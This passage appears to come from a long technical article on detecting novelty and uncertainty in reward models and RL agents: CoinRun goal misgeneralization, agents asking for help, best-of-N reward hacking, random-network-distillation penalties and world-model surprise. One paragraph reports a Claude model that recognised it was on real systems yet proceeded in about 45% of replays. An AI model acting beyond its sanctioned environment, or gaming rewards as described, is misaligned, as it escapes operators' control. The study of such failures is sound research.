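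*RewardUQ* compared four ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, and none was consistently best. The language model's size and earlier training affected the results more than the choice of method, and starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences helped considerably. The comparison used a fixed benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the methods work when an assistant is being trained to raise its score.

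Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles in a search that chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time. No more elaborate rule was reliably better, including ranking answers by their lowest score or penalizing disagreement, but differences are hard to detect because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. Across all possible panels, five judges chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than one and overrated the chosen answers less. These results suggest that averaging an ensemble's scores is useful, but that disagreement among its members is a weak warning sign.

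Other recent papers suggest changing the reward model instead of the voting rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes predicting a distribution of rewards, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds conformal intervals.

### Clipped inputs and scores that ignore size

Engineers often clip inputs to the training range before a network receives them. In the speed example, both networks would receive any speed above 1.8 m/s as 1.8. The predicted reward would stop rising, which removes one reason to accelerate. But at 6 m/s, where the true reward is −12, both networks would agree on 3.96. If another part of the reward favoured speed, such as points for arriving early, the robot would still accelerate, and no alarm based on these networks could detect the unfamiliar speed. The detector should receive the raw value even if the reward network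 receives the clipped one.

Clipping the inputs doesn't lower a classifier's confidence enough either. When Hein and colleagues clipped their enlarged noise images to the normal range of pixel values, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

Cosine similarity hides extremes in another way. It measures the angle between two lists of features,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

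and multiplying x by ten multiplies the top and the bottom by ten. A state with a speed of 1.5 and a turning rate of 0.2 has a cosine of exactly 1 with a state that has 15 and 2. A detector that searches for the most similar training state by cosine would call the second state perfectly familiar.

Layer normalization, a common component of language models, subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which removes their overall size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that the outputs of networks with layer normalization stay bounded, so their confidence does not tend to 1 far from the training data. In a reward network, this limits the score, but it also prevents a detector that reads the normalized values from distinguishing large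 original values from extremely large ones.

### What the fixes guarantee

One way to restore doubt is to treat the last layer's weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, leave the rest of the network alone and give those weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If φ is the list of features that reaches the last layer of a two-class network, the confidence becomes approximately σ(|z|), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and

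z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, φ grows in proportion to distance. The numerator and denominator of z then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a finite value and the confidence stays below 1. In the limit, the confidence is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

This guarantee can be weak. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and λ is 0.5, the confidence may still reach 98.9%. More training data usually reduces λ, which raises the bound toward 1. The proof covers only two classes, though experiments with more classes gave similar results.

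*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, strengthens the result by adding a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance from it. The fraction's denominator then grows faster than its numerator, so far from the data every class ends up with the same probability, however many classes there are. Engineers can add this function to a trained network without changing its average predictions.

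Rashid and colleagues add a "none of these" class to the classifier. Its output is computed from the squares of the features, with positive weights, so it grows with the square of the distance from the data and overtakes the outputs of the other classes. An ordinary extra class might not, because its output grows only linearly and another class's may grow faster. They prove that, with the squared features, no original class can reach a confidence of 1 in the limit. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one Hein and colleagues use, inputs moved far enough in almost any direction are assigned to the extra class. There is no such guarantee closer to the data, and the method needs someone to supply examples of unfamiliar inputs.

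An uncertainty penalty is only guaranteed to stop a reward network's score from rising forever if the uncertainty grows faster than the predicted reward. With a Bayesian last layer, the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so the cautious score (the mean minus two standard deviations) can rise forever, as it did with the ensemble. With cubic variance, the penalty eventually outgrows the predicted reward and the cautious score falls, but this may happen only at a great distance. If the standard deviation in the speed example were 0.05d^1.5, where d is the speed above 1.8 m/s, the cautious score would peak at about 51 m/s. Subtracting squared features from the reward would also bring it down eventually, but the designer would have to choose the weight, and the scores up to 1.8 m/s don't show where the peak is.

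One more score would remove the robot's incentive to accelerate beyond 1.8 m/s if both networks bent at that speed to fit it. Suppose the robot stops at 2.4 m/s, where the tighter threshold raised its alarm, and a person gives that run its true value of 3.84. The networks' slopes beyond 1.8 m/s would then change from 1.0 and 1.1 to −0.2.

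## CoinRun: a detector that reads features the agent never learned

The networks in the speed example received the unusual speed as an input, but a network that works from pixels can lose the unusual part of a scene before any detector reads its features. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, running right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.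 The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The written reward is still correct in CoinRun, because a coin in the middle of a level is worth 10 like any other. The fault is in the policy rather than in the reward, as it was in Lavaland, but the agent needs the same kind of warning. A misplaced coin is a joint novelty, because the agent has seen coins and mid-level ledges before but never a coin on such a ledge.

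More varied training reduces the problem. Agents missed the coin much less often when its position was random in 2% of the training levels. But in a similar maze game, where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies ways of choosing training situations that separate the true goal from its proxy. These methods can only choose among situations the simulator can produce, so someone still has to build a simulator in which the coin can move.

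### What made the agent ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained one agent on the original levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 of the new levels. Whenever a signal crossed its threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step.

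They tried seven signals. Five came from the agent's choice of action: the highest action probability, the highest logit (the raw score behind a probability), the probability and logit of the action it picked, and the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. The other two came from Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map ordinary inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from its centre. One version took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's penultimate layer, which holds the features the agent uses to compute its action.

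The researchers set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from ordinary levels. An action signal with its threshold at 20% therefore has a false alarm rate of 20% per step. On the new levels it also asked for help on very nearly 20% of steps, and the two rates stayed close at the other percentiles too. Two sets of scores with the same percentiles have an AUROC of 0.5, so these signals could hardly distinguish steps on new levels from steps on old ones. (In fairness, many steps on a new level look just like training.)

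With every signal, the agent still reached the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, though Trinh and colleagues show the gains only as curves. The action signals mostly fired too late, at the far right wall after the agent had already passed the coin, and seldom fired beside the coin itself. Deep SVDD did clearly better on the agent's features, but only slightly better on raw images.

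The researchers also had the agent ask at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This did better than all the action signals and about as well as Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests help because many come early in the level. The detector on the agent's features also triggered requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin.

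Asking for help at random works when help at any one of many steps is enough. If the expert could correct the agent's course at any of 20 steps, asking 10% of the time would bring help at least once in 88% of cases. If a single step decides the outcome, the same rate would bring help at that step in 10% of cases. A robot about to take an irreversible step is in the second situation, so the CoinRun result doesn't justify relying on random requests there.

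### Was the coin in the network at all?

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate policy on the new levels. At each step, this policy decided only whether to let the agent act or call the expert. One version received the raw image and the other received the agent's features.

| Input to the asking policy | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
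|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both did far better than any of the seven signals, but only the first responded to the coin. The second triggered near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin.

Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in their agent's critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

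This is good evidence that the coin had little influence, but it doesn't prove that the features contained no trace of it. Asking near ledges worked well, so the second policy would have gained little from detecting a faint coin signal. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the real one somewhat less often. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's features alone would be a more direct test. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found channels that tracked the goal object, a piece of cheese, in another network, which was trained on mazes with the cheese towards the top right.

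### Why a better detector would not help

Suppose a state consists of the coin's position c and everything else, u, and that training has produced features φ that ignore the coin, so φ(u, c) = h(u). For any detector g that reads those features, and any two coin positions c and c′,

g(φ(u, c)) = g(h(u))

g(φ(u, c′)) = g(h(u))

The scores are equal, so the detector raises an alarm for both states or for neither. Changing the threshold, the detector or the amount of calibration data makes no difference. The same is true of the five action signals, because the agent computes its action probabilities from the same features, and of any ensemble whose members share that layer. In Lavaland, a classifier's labels hid the lava in the same way.

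If the features retain a little information about the coin, the scores can differ, but only slightly. When g changes by at most K per unit of change in the features, the two scores differ by at most K‖φ(u, c) − φ(u, c′)‖. A small difference is hard to distinguish from the scores' ordinary variation from step to step.

The proof assumes that the network has discarded the feature. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain Feature Collapse* why training would do this. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict the disease. They prove that a classifier that keeps only the information it needs to predict its labels keeps none about the kind of image. Real networks compress less than the theorem assumes, so they also measured the effect on collections such as tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food. The table gives average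 false alarm rates per image at 95% detection for detectors based on the distance to nearby training images.

| Features the detector reads | Unrelated images | New classes of the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on the task | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| DINOv2, a general-purpose image network | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 as a first filter, then the trained network | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The two-stage detector nearly solves the problem of unrelated images, such as handwritten digits among tissue slides. But because the game and all its objects are familiar, a misplaced coin belongs in the last column, where the filter brought almost no improvement.

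*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a more extreme example of the same kind. A classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats. Mahalanobis distance on its features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

### Wallpaper

A detector could instead read the raw image, which does contain the coin, but one that compares pixels gives them all equal weight, whatever they show. Suppose the coin covers 16 pixels of the screen and the wallpaper behind the level covers 2,400. If each pixel changes by the same amount, new wallpaper changes the squared distance between images 150 times as much as a new coin does. A threshold low enough to catch the coin would also raise an alarm at every new background. Trinh and colleagues suggest that Deep SVDD may have achieved so little with raw images because the coin is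 tiny compared with the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters.

The asking policy received the same raw images and never asked when the coin was absent, so the images contained the information it needed. It could use that information because it had learned from rewards on the new levels which differences mattered. A detector fitted only to ordinary levels has no such rewards to learn from.

### Features that preserve distance

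One compromise is to train the network on its task but prevent it from merging different inputs. The features f must then satisfy

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for some a above zero. The left-hand side ensures that different inputs get different features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) pursue this with layers that compute x + g(x). A constraint on the weights keeps any change in g(x) below a fraction α of the change in x, so the layer's output must change by at least 1 − α times as much as its input.

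The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth (0.5¹⁰) of the difference between two inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that most such work gets better results with α above 1, where the guarantee no longer holds. Image networks also shrink the picture as they process it, which merges some inputs despite the constraint. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the constraint reduced the loss of features but did not significantly improve detection on more complex tasks.

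The designer also has to choose which distance to preserve, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this choice as difficult for high-dimensional data. The usual choice is the distance between pixel values, which again includes differences in the wallpaper.

### Similarity measured by future reward

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a distance that ignores wallpaper by design. Two states are close if every action brings similar reward now and leads to states that are themselves close:

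d(s, s′) = maxₐ [(1 − c)|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c W(P(s, a), P(s′, a))]

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts, and P(s, a) is the distribution of next states. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Zhang and colleagues train a network so that distances between its features match d. In a driving simulator, their method learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

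In theory, this distance works well for CoinRun when the reward is correct. Two states that differ only in wallpaper are at distance 0. With c = 0.9, two states that differ in whether the next step collects the coin are at least 0.1 × 10 = 1 apart. But the network learns the distance from training levels, where the coin is always by the wall. Features that encode only the agent's distance from the wall could fit the coin's reward equally well in those levels.

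Using the designed reward as R in the formula adds a fault that no amount of data can correct. If the robot vacuum cleaner's reward counts the coloured sand in the child's picture as dust, and the machine can collect it just as easily, then the picture and an ordinary dusty floor bring the same designed reward now and after any sequence of actions, so the distance between them is exactly 0. An alarm is most needed in states where the designed reward omits something important, but the distance can reflect an omitted feature only through its effects on things the reward counts. For example, the clear-weather car might separate icy roads from dry ones because skidding causes lane departures, which its reward does count.

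### Learning when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the CoinRun study by the same four researchers to 19 environments, including other video games and simulated robot arms. It compared 23 methods for deciding when an expert should take control and when the agent should take it back. Each method's score was the reward it collected minus a penalty for the expert's time.

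No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest methods. Action signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers also trained asking policies directly on the test tasks, as in the CoinRun study. In 15 environments, policies that included the raw observations generally worked better than those that relied on the agent's own features or action probabilities.

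Danesh and colleagues had to choose the thresholds without access to the test tasks, so they tuned them on the training tasks, using the agent as the expert and a weaker, less trained agent as the novice. Choosing thresholds based on true test performance instead changed little in most environments. Replacing the simple threshold rules with policies trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 environments. The main weakness was therefore in the rules for deciding when to ask the expert, and better calibration would have added little.

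An agent can also use past requests to learn when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on records of when human help had let an exploring robot cover more ground. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot in ten-minute sessions. The learned policy sent an average of 10.7 alerts, against 17.0 for a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot stopped moving or stopped finding new ground. The robot also explored more ground with the learned policy (678 square metres against 596), and participants reported a lower workload.

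The training signal is a concern when the reward is designed. The robot received −1 for an unanswered alert if it made progress anyway, where progress meant exploring new area. A robot moving quickly over ground it ought to avoid would therefore learn not to send alerts. The CoinRun agent was in much the same position, since it made steady progress to the right until it reached the wall.

Language-model agents can also learn to ask questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that most of the leading agents it tested failed confidently without asking for missing information. Training a smaller model with a reward for well-chosen questions improved both its questions and its results, including in other domains. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that an agent deciding whether to act, look again or ask should also consider whether the action can be undone.

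### When the signs do not change the action

Signs of an unfamiliar setting give no protection unless they change what the agent does. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 clearly described about 1% of the outputs it received as signs of a real system. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to be real. When the researchers replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the system was real, the model said so in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45%, as before. When explicitly notified that the system was on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan in every replay, though in 22% of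 them it looked for a simulated way to continue.

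## Choosing among language-model answers: novelty measured inside the reward model

In CoinRun, the detector used features from the agent's policy, which relied little on the coin. When a reward model supplies the designed reward, a detector can instead use the reward model's features to look for answers unfamiliar to that model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this in *From Curiosity to Caution* on a language model that writes many answers to a question and keeps one.

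### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a program draws N answers to the same question from a language model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to improve answers with extra computation.

Drawing more candidates yields more good answers, but also more answers of kinds the reward model never learned to score correctly. Suppose one answer in 200 is of an odd kind that the reward model scores above every good answer. The chance that at least one such answer appears is 0.5% with one candidate, 8% with 16, and 92% with 512. The program returns the highest-scoring candidate, so it returns an odd answer whenever one appears. This happens more often as the number of candidates grows, even though the reward model's accuracy on an average answer stays the same.

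Accuracy therefore often rises with N at first and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N.

### Learning to copy a random network

Yu and colleagues use a detector from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which had the opposite aim. It gave game-playing agents a bonus for novelty so that they would seek out new states. A target network with fixed random weights turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list, and the bonus is its squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

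A linear example shows why the error is larger on unfamiliar inputs. Let the target compute 3a + 2b from two features, and let the predictor start at a − b. If b is zero in every training example, training corrects the weight on a but gives no reason to change the weight on b. The predictor ends at 3a − b, and its squared error is (3b)² = 9b². An input with b = 0 has no error and an input with b = 2 has an error of 36. (An extreme value of a also has no error, so this linear version would miss the very fast robot in the speed example.)

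Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of examples grew. They also noted that a good enough predictor could copy the target on every input, so that nothing would look new, but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor on the digits.

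*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the error as an unnormalized distance in a learned space rather than a count of visits, so an engineer can't tell from its size how rare a state is.

### From bonus to penalty

Subtracting the error from the reward, rather than adding it, makes the agent avoid unfamiliar inputs. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning tried this first, and early results suggested the error did not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to how the networks combined states with actions, which made it hard for the agent to reduce the penalty. When they changed the design, the method performed about as well as ensembles.

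Yu and colleagues apply the reversal to best-of-N selection. For a question x and an answer y, the cautious score is

r̂(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, P is the predictor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target T now consists of the reward model's internal features, taken after its tenth layer, and is no longer random.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, wrote all the answers. The predictor trained on up to 5,000 examples built from the training questions in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the same model's answers to them. Nobody had to mark those answers right or wrong. Yu and colleagues tested values of N up to 512 on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of non-mathematical reasoning tasks. They rescaled the reward and the copying error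 to have the same mean and variance.

The score they tested differs slightly from the formula. Its weight w runs from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (copying error alone), which implies a mixture such as (1 − w) × reward − w × error. At w = 0.8, that mixture ranks answers the same way as the formula with λ = 4.

Each cell in the table shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

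| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Copying error alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 15.5% is the relative gain of the combined score at its best N over the reward model at N = 512. The paper also reports that accuracy improves steadily with N, but accuracy with the combined score fell 1.5 points after its peak. Still, the penalty removes most of the decline, and the method needs only one reward model, while an ensemble needs several.

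### When ignoring the reward works best

On the other two datasets, the best rule was to ignore the reward and return the answer with the smallest copying error. On BigBench-Hard, the answers the reward model scored highest among 512 candidates were almost always wrong, so giving its score any weight made a wrong choice more likely. The penalty reduced this effect but did not make the reward usable.

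Choosing by familiarity improved accuracy over drawing an answer at random. With N = 1, every rule returns the same randomly drawn answer, so such an answer can have been correct at most about 17% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the most familiar of 512. Familiar answers from this model were evidently more likely to be correct. But a program that chooses this way imitates the model's usual behaviour instead of pursuing the designed reward, and it would reject an unusually good answer as readily as an unusually bad one. An operator would also need a set of questions with known answers to find out that the reward should be given no weight.

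A predictor trained on school mathematics helped with BigBench-Hard even though every answer there should look unfamiliar to it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) helps explain why, by pointing out that a scoring error shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one is chosen. If the unfamiliar subject adds 5 to the copying error of every answer, the ranking stays the same. But if an alarm's threshold were set on GSM8K answers, the extra 5 could trigger it on every BigBench-Hard question, including those the model answered correctly.

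Good answer selection is therefore weaker evidence that a method detects novelty than it looks. Yu and colleagues measure the accuracy of the chosen answers but don't report a false alarm rate or AUROC. Their method also always returns an answer, even if all 512 candidates are unfamiliar.

### Wrong sums and missing markers

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry two people do, which is 100 pounds. A long, step-by-step answer arrived at 50 by halving the wrong number. The reward model ranked this answer first among 1,000, but the combined score ranked it 996th.

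That answer also left out the four hash signs that the instructions required before the final number. The other two overrated answers that the paper prints in full also have both a mistake in the reasoning and no hash signs. We can't tell from the examples which fault raised the copying error, but the missing hash signs are the more likely cause. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out.

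The experiments did not include a useful comparison with a one-line program that discards answers without the marker. If that program recovered most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K, the result would be little evidence that the method finds bad reasoning. The reward model does make a real error when it scores an answer without the marker too highly, but the designer could have written a rule to catch it.

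### The reward model's features against random ones

Yu and colleagues also tested the original method, which uses a random network as the target. On GSM8K with a weight of 0.8, its accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the predictor copied the reward model's features and 71.2% for reward alone in the same test. Random features somewhat reduced the drop in accuracy at large N, but their best accuracy did not exceed the 78.9% best for reward alone at any weight.

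Yu and colleagues conclude that a useful novelty score must use features that are meaningful for the task. Such features can still miss relevant information, as the policy's features did in CoinRun. If the reward model's features don't capture whether a sum is correct, two answers that differ only in that sum will get nearly the same reward and penalty.

The predictor can also be too good at copying the reward model's features, as Burda and colleagues feared. Predictors built like the reward model had about half the copying error of simpler ones, but using them to select answers gave slightly worse results. At N = 512, 78.4% to 80.2% of the selected answers were correct, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler predictors. Choosing a predictor by its training error would therefore lead an engineer to the less accurate option.

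### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats plain best-of-N selection in a simplified setting, which they say is not a realistic model of language. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The true reward is linear and depends only on a few directions, which span a subspace V. The learned reward is also linear and is exactly right within V, but it may respond to directions outside V that don't affect the true reward. The predictor trains only on answers inside V, and its target is random.

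Under these assumptions, the copying error measures how far an answer lies outside V, just as 9b² did in the small example. As N grows without limit, the cautious choice approaches 100% of the best reward available among the candidates. Plain best-of-N obtains a fixed share of it,

1 / √(1 + q)

where q is the variance of the reward model's error divided by the variance of the true reward. If the two variances are equal, the share is 71%.

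Because that share is fixed and the best available reward grows with N, plain best-of-N keeps improving in this setting. The theorem describes a reward model that captures only part of the benefit of extra candidates, so it does not account for the fall from 79.3% to 71.5%.

The theorem and the experiments also differ in their training data. In the experiments, the predictor learned from ordinary answers by the same language model that wrote the candidates. In the theorem's setting, such answers would extend outside V, and a linear predictor trained on them would match the target everywhere, leaving no penalty. The proof also covers random targets, which did worse in the experiments. The real system presumably works because its predictor matches the target imperfectly on rare answers, an effect the theorem leaves out.

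The guarantee is also useful only when N is very large. Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error each have variance 1, λ is 1, and there are 100 independent directions outside V, each with variance 1. The proof then allows an average loss of about 10 units of reward. The best of 512 answers is only about 3 units better than an average one, and N must exceed 10²¹ before the proof guarantees any improvement over an average answer. The allowed loss is this large because the penalty weights every unfamiliar direction equally, including the many in which the reward model makes no mistake.

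### Closer to the training data, but less certain

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a distance measure and an ensemble gave opposite results. They trained three versions of a language model on human preferences, with a weak, medium or strong pull towards its original behaviour. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning, using the average score of three reward models, and checked its true performance on GSM8K.

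With a stronger pull, answers were closer to the reward models' training data, where scores are usually expected to be reliable. Their average cosine distance from the centre of that data was about 0.175 for the weakest pull and 0.163 for the strongest. But as the pull strengthened, the standard deviation of the three reward models' scores rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, and the paper's measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146.

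This is thin evidence for a general rule. Three settings would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The researchers measured distance before the reinforcement learning and disagreement during it, so the figures describe different answers. They conclude that the strong pull moved answers away from the training data, but their measurements show the reverse. They also blame a loss of variety in the model's outputs, but the entropy they measured was nearly the same in all three versions.

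An answer can be close to the centre of the training features and still be unlike any training answer. Suppose half the training answers have features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), so the centre is (0.5, 0.5). Every training answer then has a cosine distance of 0.29 from the centre. A new answer with features (1, 1) has a distance of 0, so it looks more familiar than the training data, although no training answer combined the two features. A fall from 0.175 to 0.163 could therefore mean that the answers became more typical, or that they moved into a region near the centre that contains no training answers.

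Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared three distance measures. They trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences, and had GPT-4 mark which answers exploited the reward. In that model's features, Mahalanobis distance from the original language model's answers clearly separated the exploiting answers from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was near zero for all answers. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably exploit the reward.

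A feature distance therefore depends on the network, the reference answers and the formula, and an engineer has to check each combination against answers of known quality. The copying error also depends on how the predictor was built. It worked with features from an ordinary reward model, so the finding by Miao and colleagues doesn't rule out using them. However, the copying error's success on GSM8K may be due in large part to the missing markers.

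### One answer or forty actions

Best-of-N makes a single choice for each question, and a bad answer to one doesn't affect the next. A robot that selects actions this way chooses again every few steps, in a situation its earlier choices produced. If each choice had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, an episode with 40 choices would have a 33% chance of including at least one unsafe choice.

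Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied simulated robot arms that choose an action up to 40 times in an episode. A second simulator with deliberate errors predicted the result of each candidate action. In one analysis, the researchers discarded every action that this simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. The number of unsafe decisions that remained rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of the rise may come from 268 decisions that the first count leaves out because none of the 5 candidates passed the filter. A filter based on the second simulator's predictions can't remove the remaining unsafe actions, because that simulator predicts that they are safe.

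Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. The severe reversals occurred in particular tasks, which the researchers selected after seeing the results.

Bakshi and Bose found larger losses with reward models trained on human preferences. Their simulated robots compared 256 candidate plans at every step. Searching harder for high-scoring plans cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models matched 75% to 97% of held-out test preferences. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The policy that supplied the starting plans opened it in all 10 runs, but hard search with a reward model trained on one person's 300 judgments failed in all 20 runs.

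The safest remedy tested uses 100 ranked pairs of plans to estimate how much the reward model's error varies among the robot's own candidate plans, and limits the search accordingly. On two of the arm tasks, it kept 86% to 94% of the original policy's return. The true reward supplied the rankings in these experiments, but a person would have to supply them for a deployed robot, and the method cannot detect a bias that this person shares with the reward model.

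## Game agents with world models: surprise, random screens and real change

The robot arms in the last example used a second simulator to predict what each candidate action would do. A world model is a neural network that learns to make such predictions from the agent's own experience. It usually predicts the next latent state, a compressed code for what the camera or screen will show, because predicting every pixel is harder. When the environment no longer works as it did in training, the predictions should be less accurate, and the size of the error can serve as a novelty score.

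### A limit that the model computes for itself

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector of this kind on DreamerV2, a world model that trains an agent on imagined experience. At each step DreamerV2 holds a summary h of what has happened so far and makes two guesses at the latent state z. The first guess uses only h, and the second also uses the new image x. The novelty score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the second guess from the first:

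surprise = KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)]

If the history already predicted the image, the image changes little and the score is near zero.

Instead of choosing a threshold by hand, Zollicoffer and colleagues run the model again with an empty history h₀ and raise an alarm when

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

The right side measures how much the image improves the guess of a model with no history. A useful history leaves less for the image to add, so the left side should be smaller on ordinary steps. When the history is misleading, the image has more to correct.

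Suppose z is the lane of a car on a four-lane road. Without a history, each lane has a probability of 25%. The image raises the probability of the true lane to 97%, which makes the limit 1.22 nats. If the true lane already had a probability of 90% based on the history, the surprise is 0.04 nats. If a different lane had 90% and the other three shared the rest equally, the surprise is 3.20 nats, which exceeds the limit and sets off the alarm.

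DreamerV2 describes each frame with 32 such variables. If they were independent and all behaved like the lane, each side of the inequality would be a sum over all 32, and 12 variables would have to be this wrong at once to trigger an alarm. Real latent variables don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a change in one small part of the screen, such as a misplaced coin, could well stay under the limit. The bound can also cause false alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that ordinary data may violate it, because KL divergence is not a true distance.

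### Invisible cars and stiff joints

The researchers trained agents in a grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies. During the test, they changed something, such as the controls, the gravity or the length of a limb, without retraining the agents.

The researchers compared the bound with two other detectors. RIQN is an ensemble of five networks that predicts each feature and keeps a running total of the deviations. PP-MARE compares the image the world model generates before receiving the new frame with the one it generates afterwards. Both need thresholds, which they tuned for each environment. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the average detection delay in steps.

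| Change | KL bound | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
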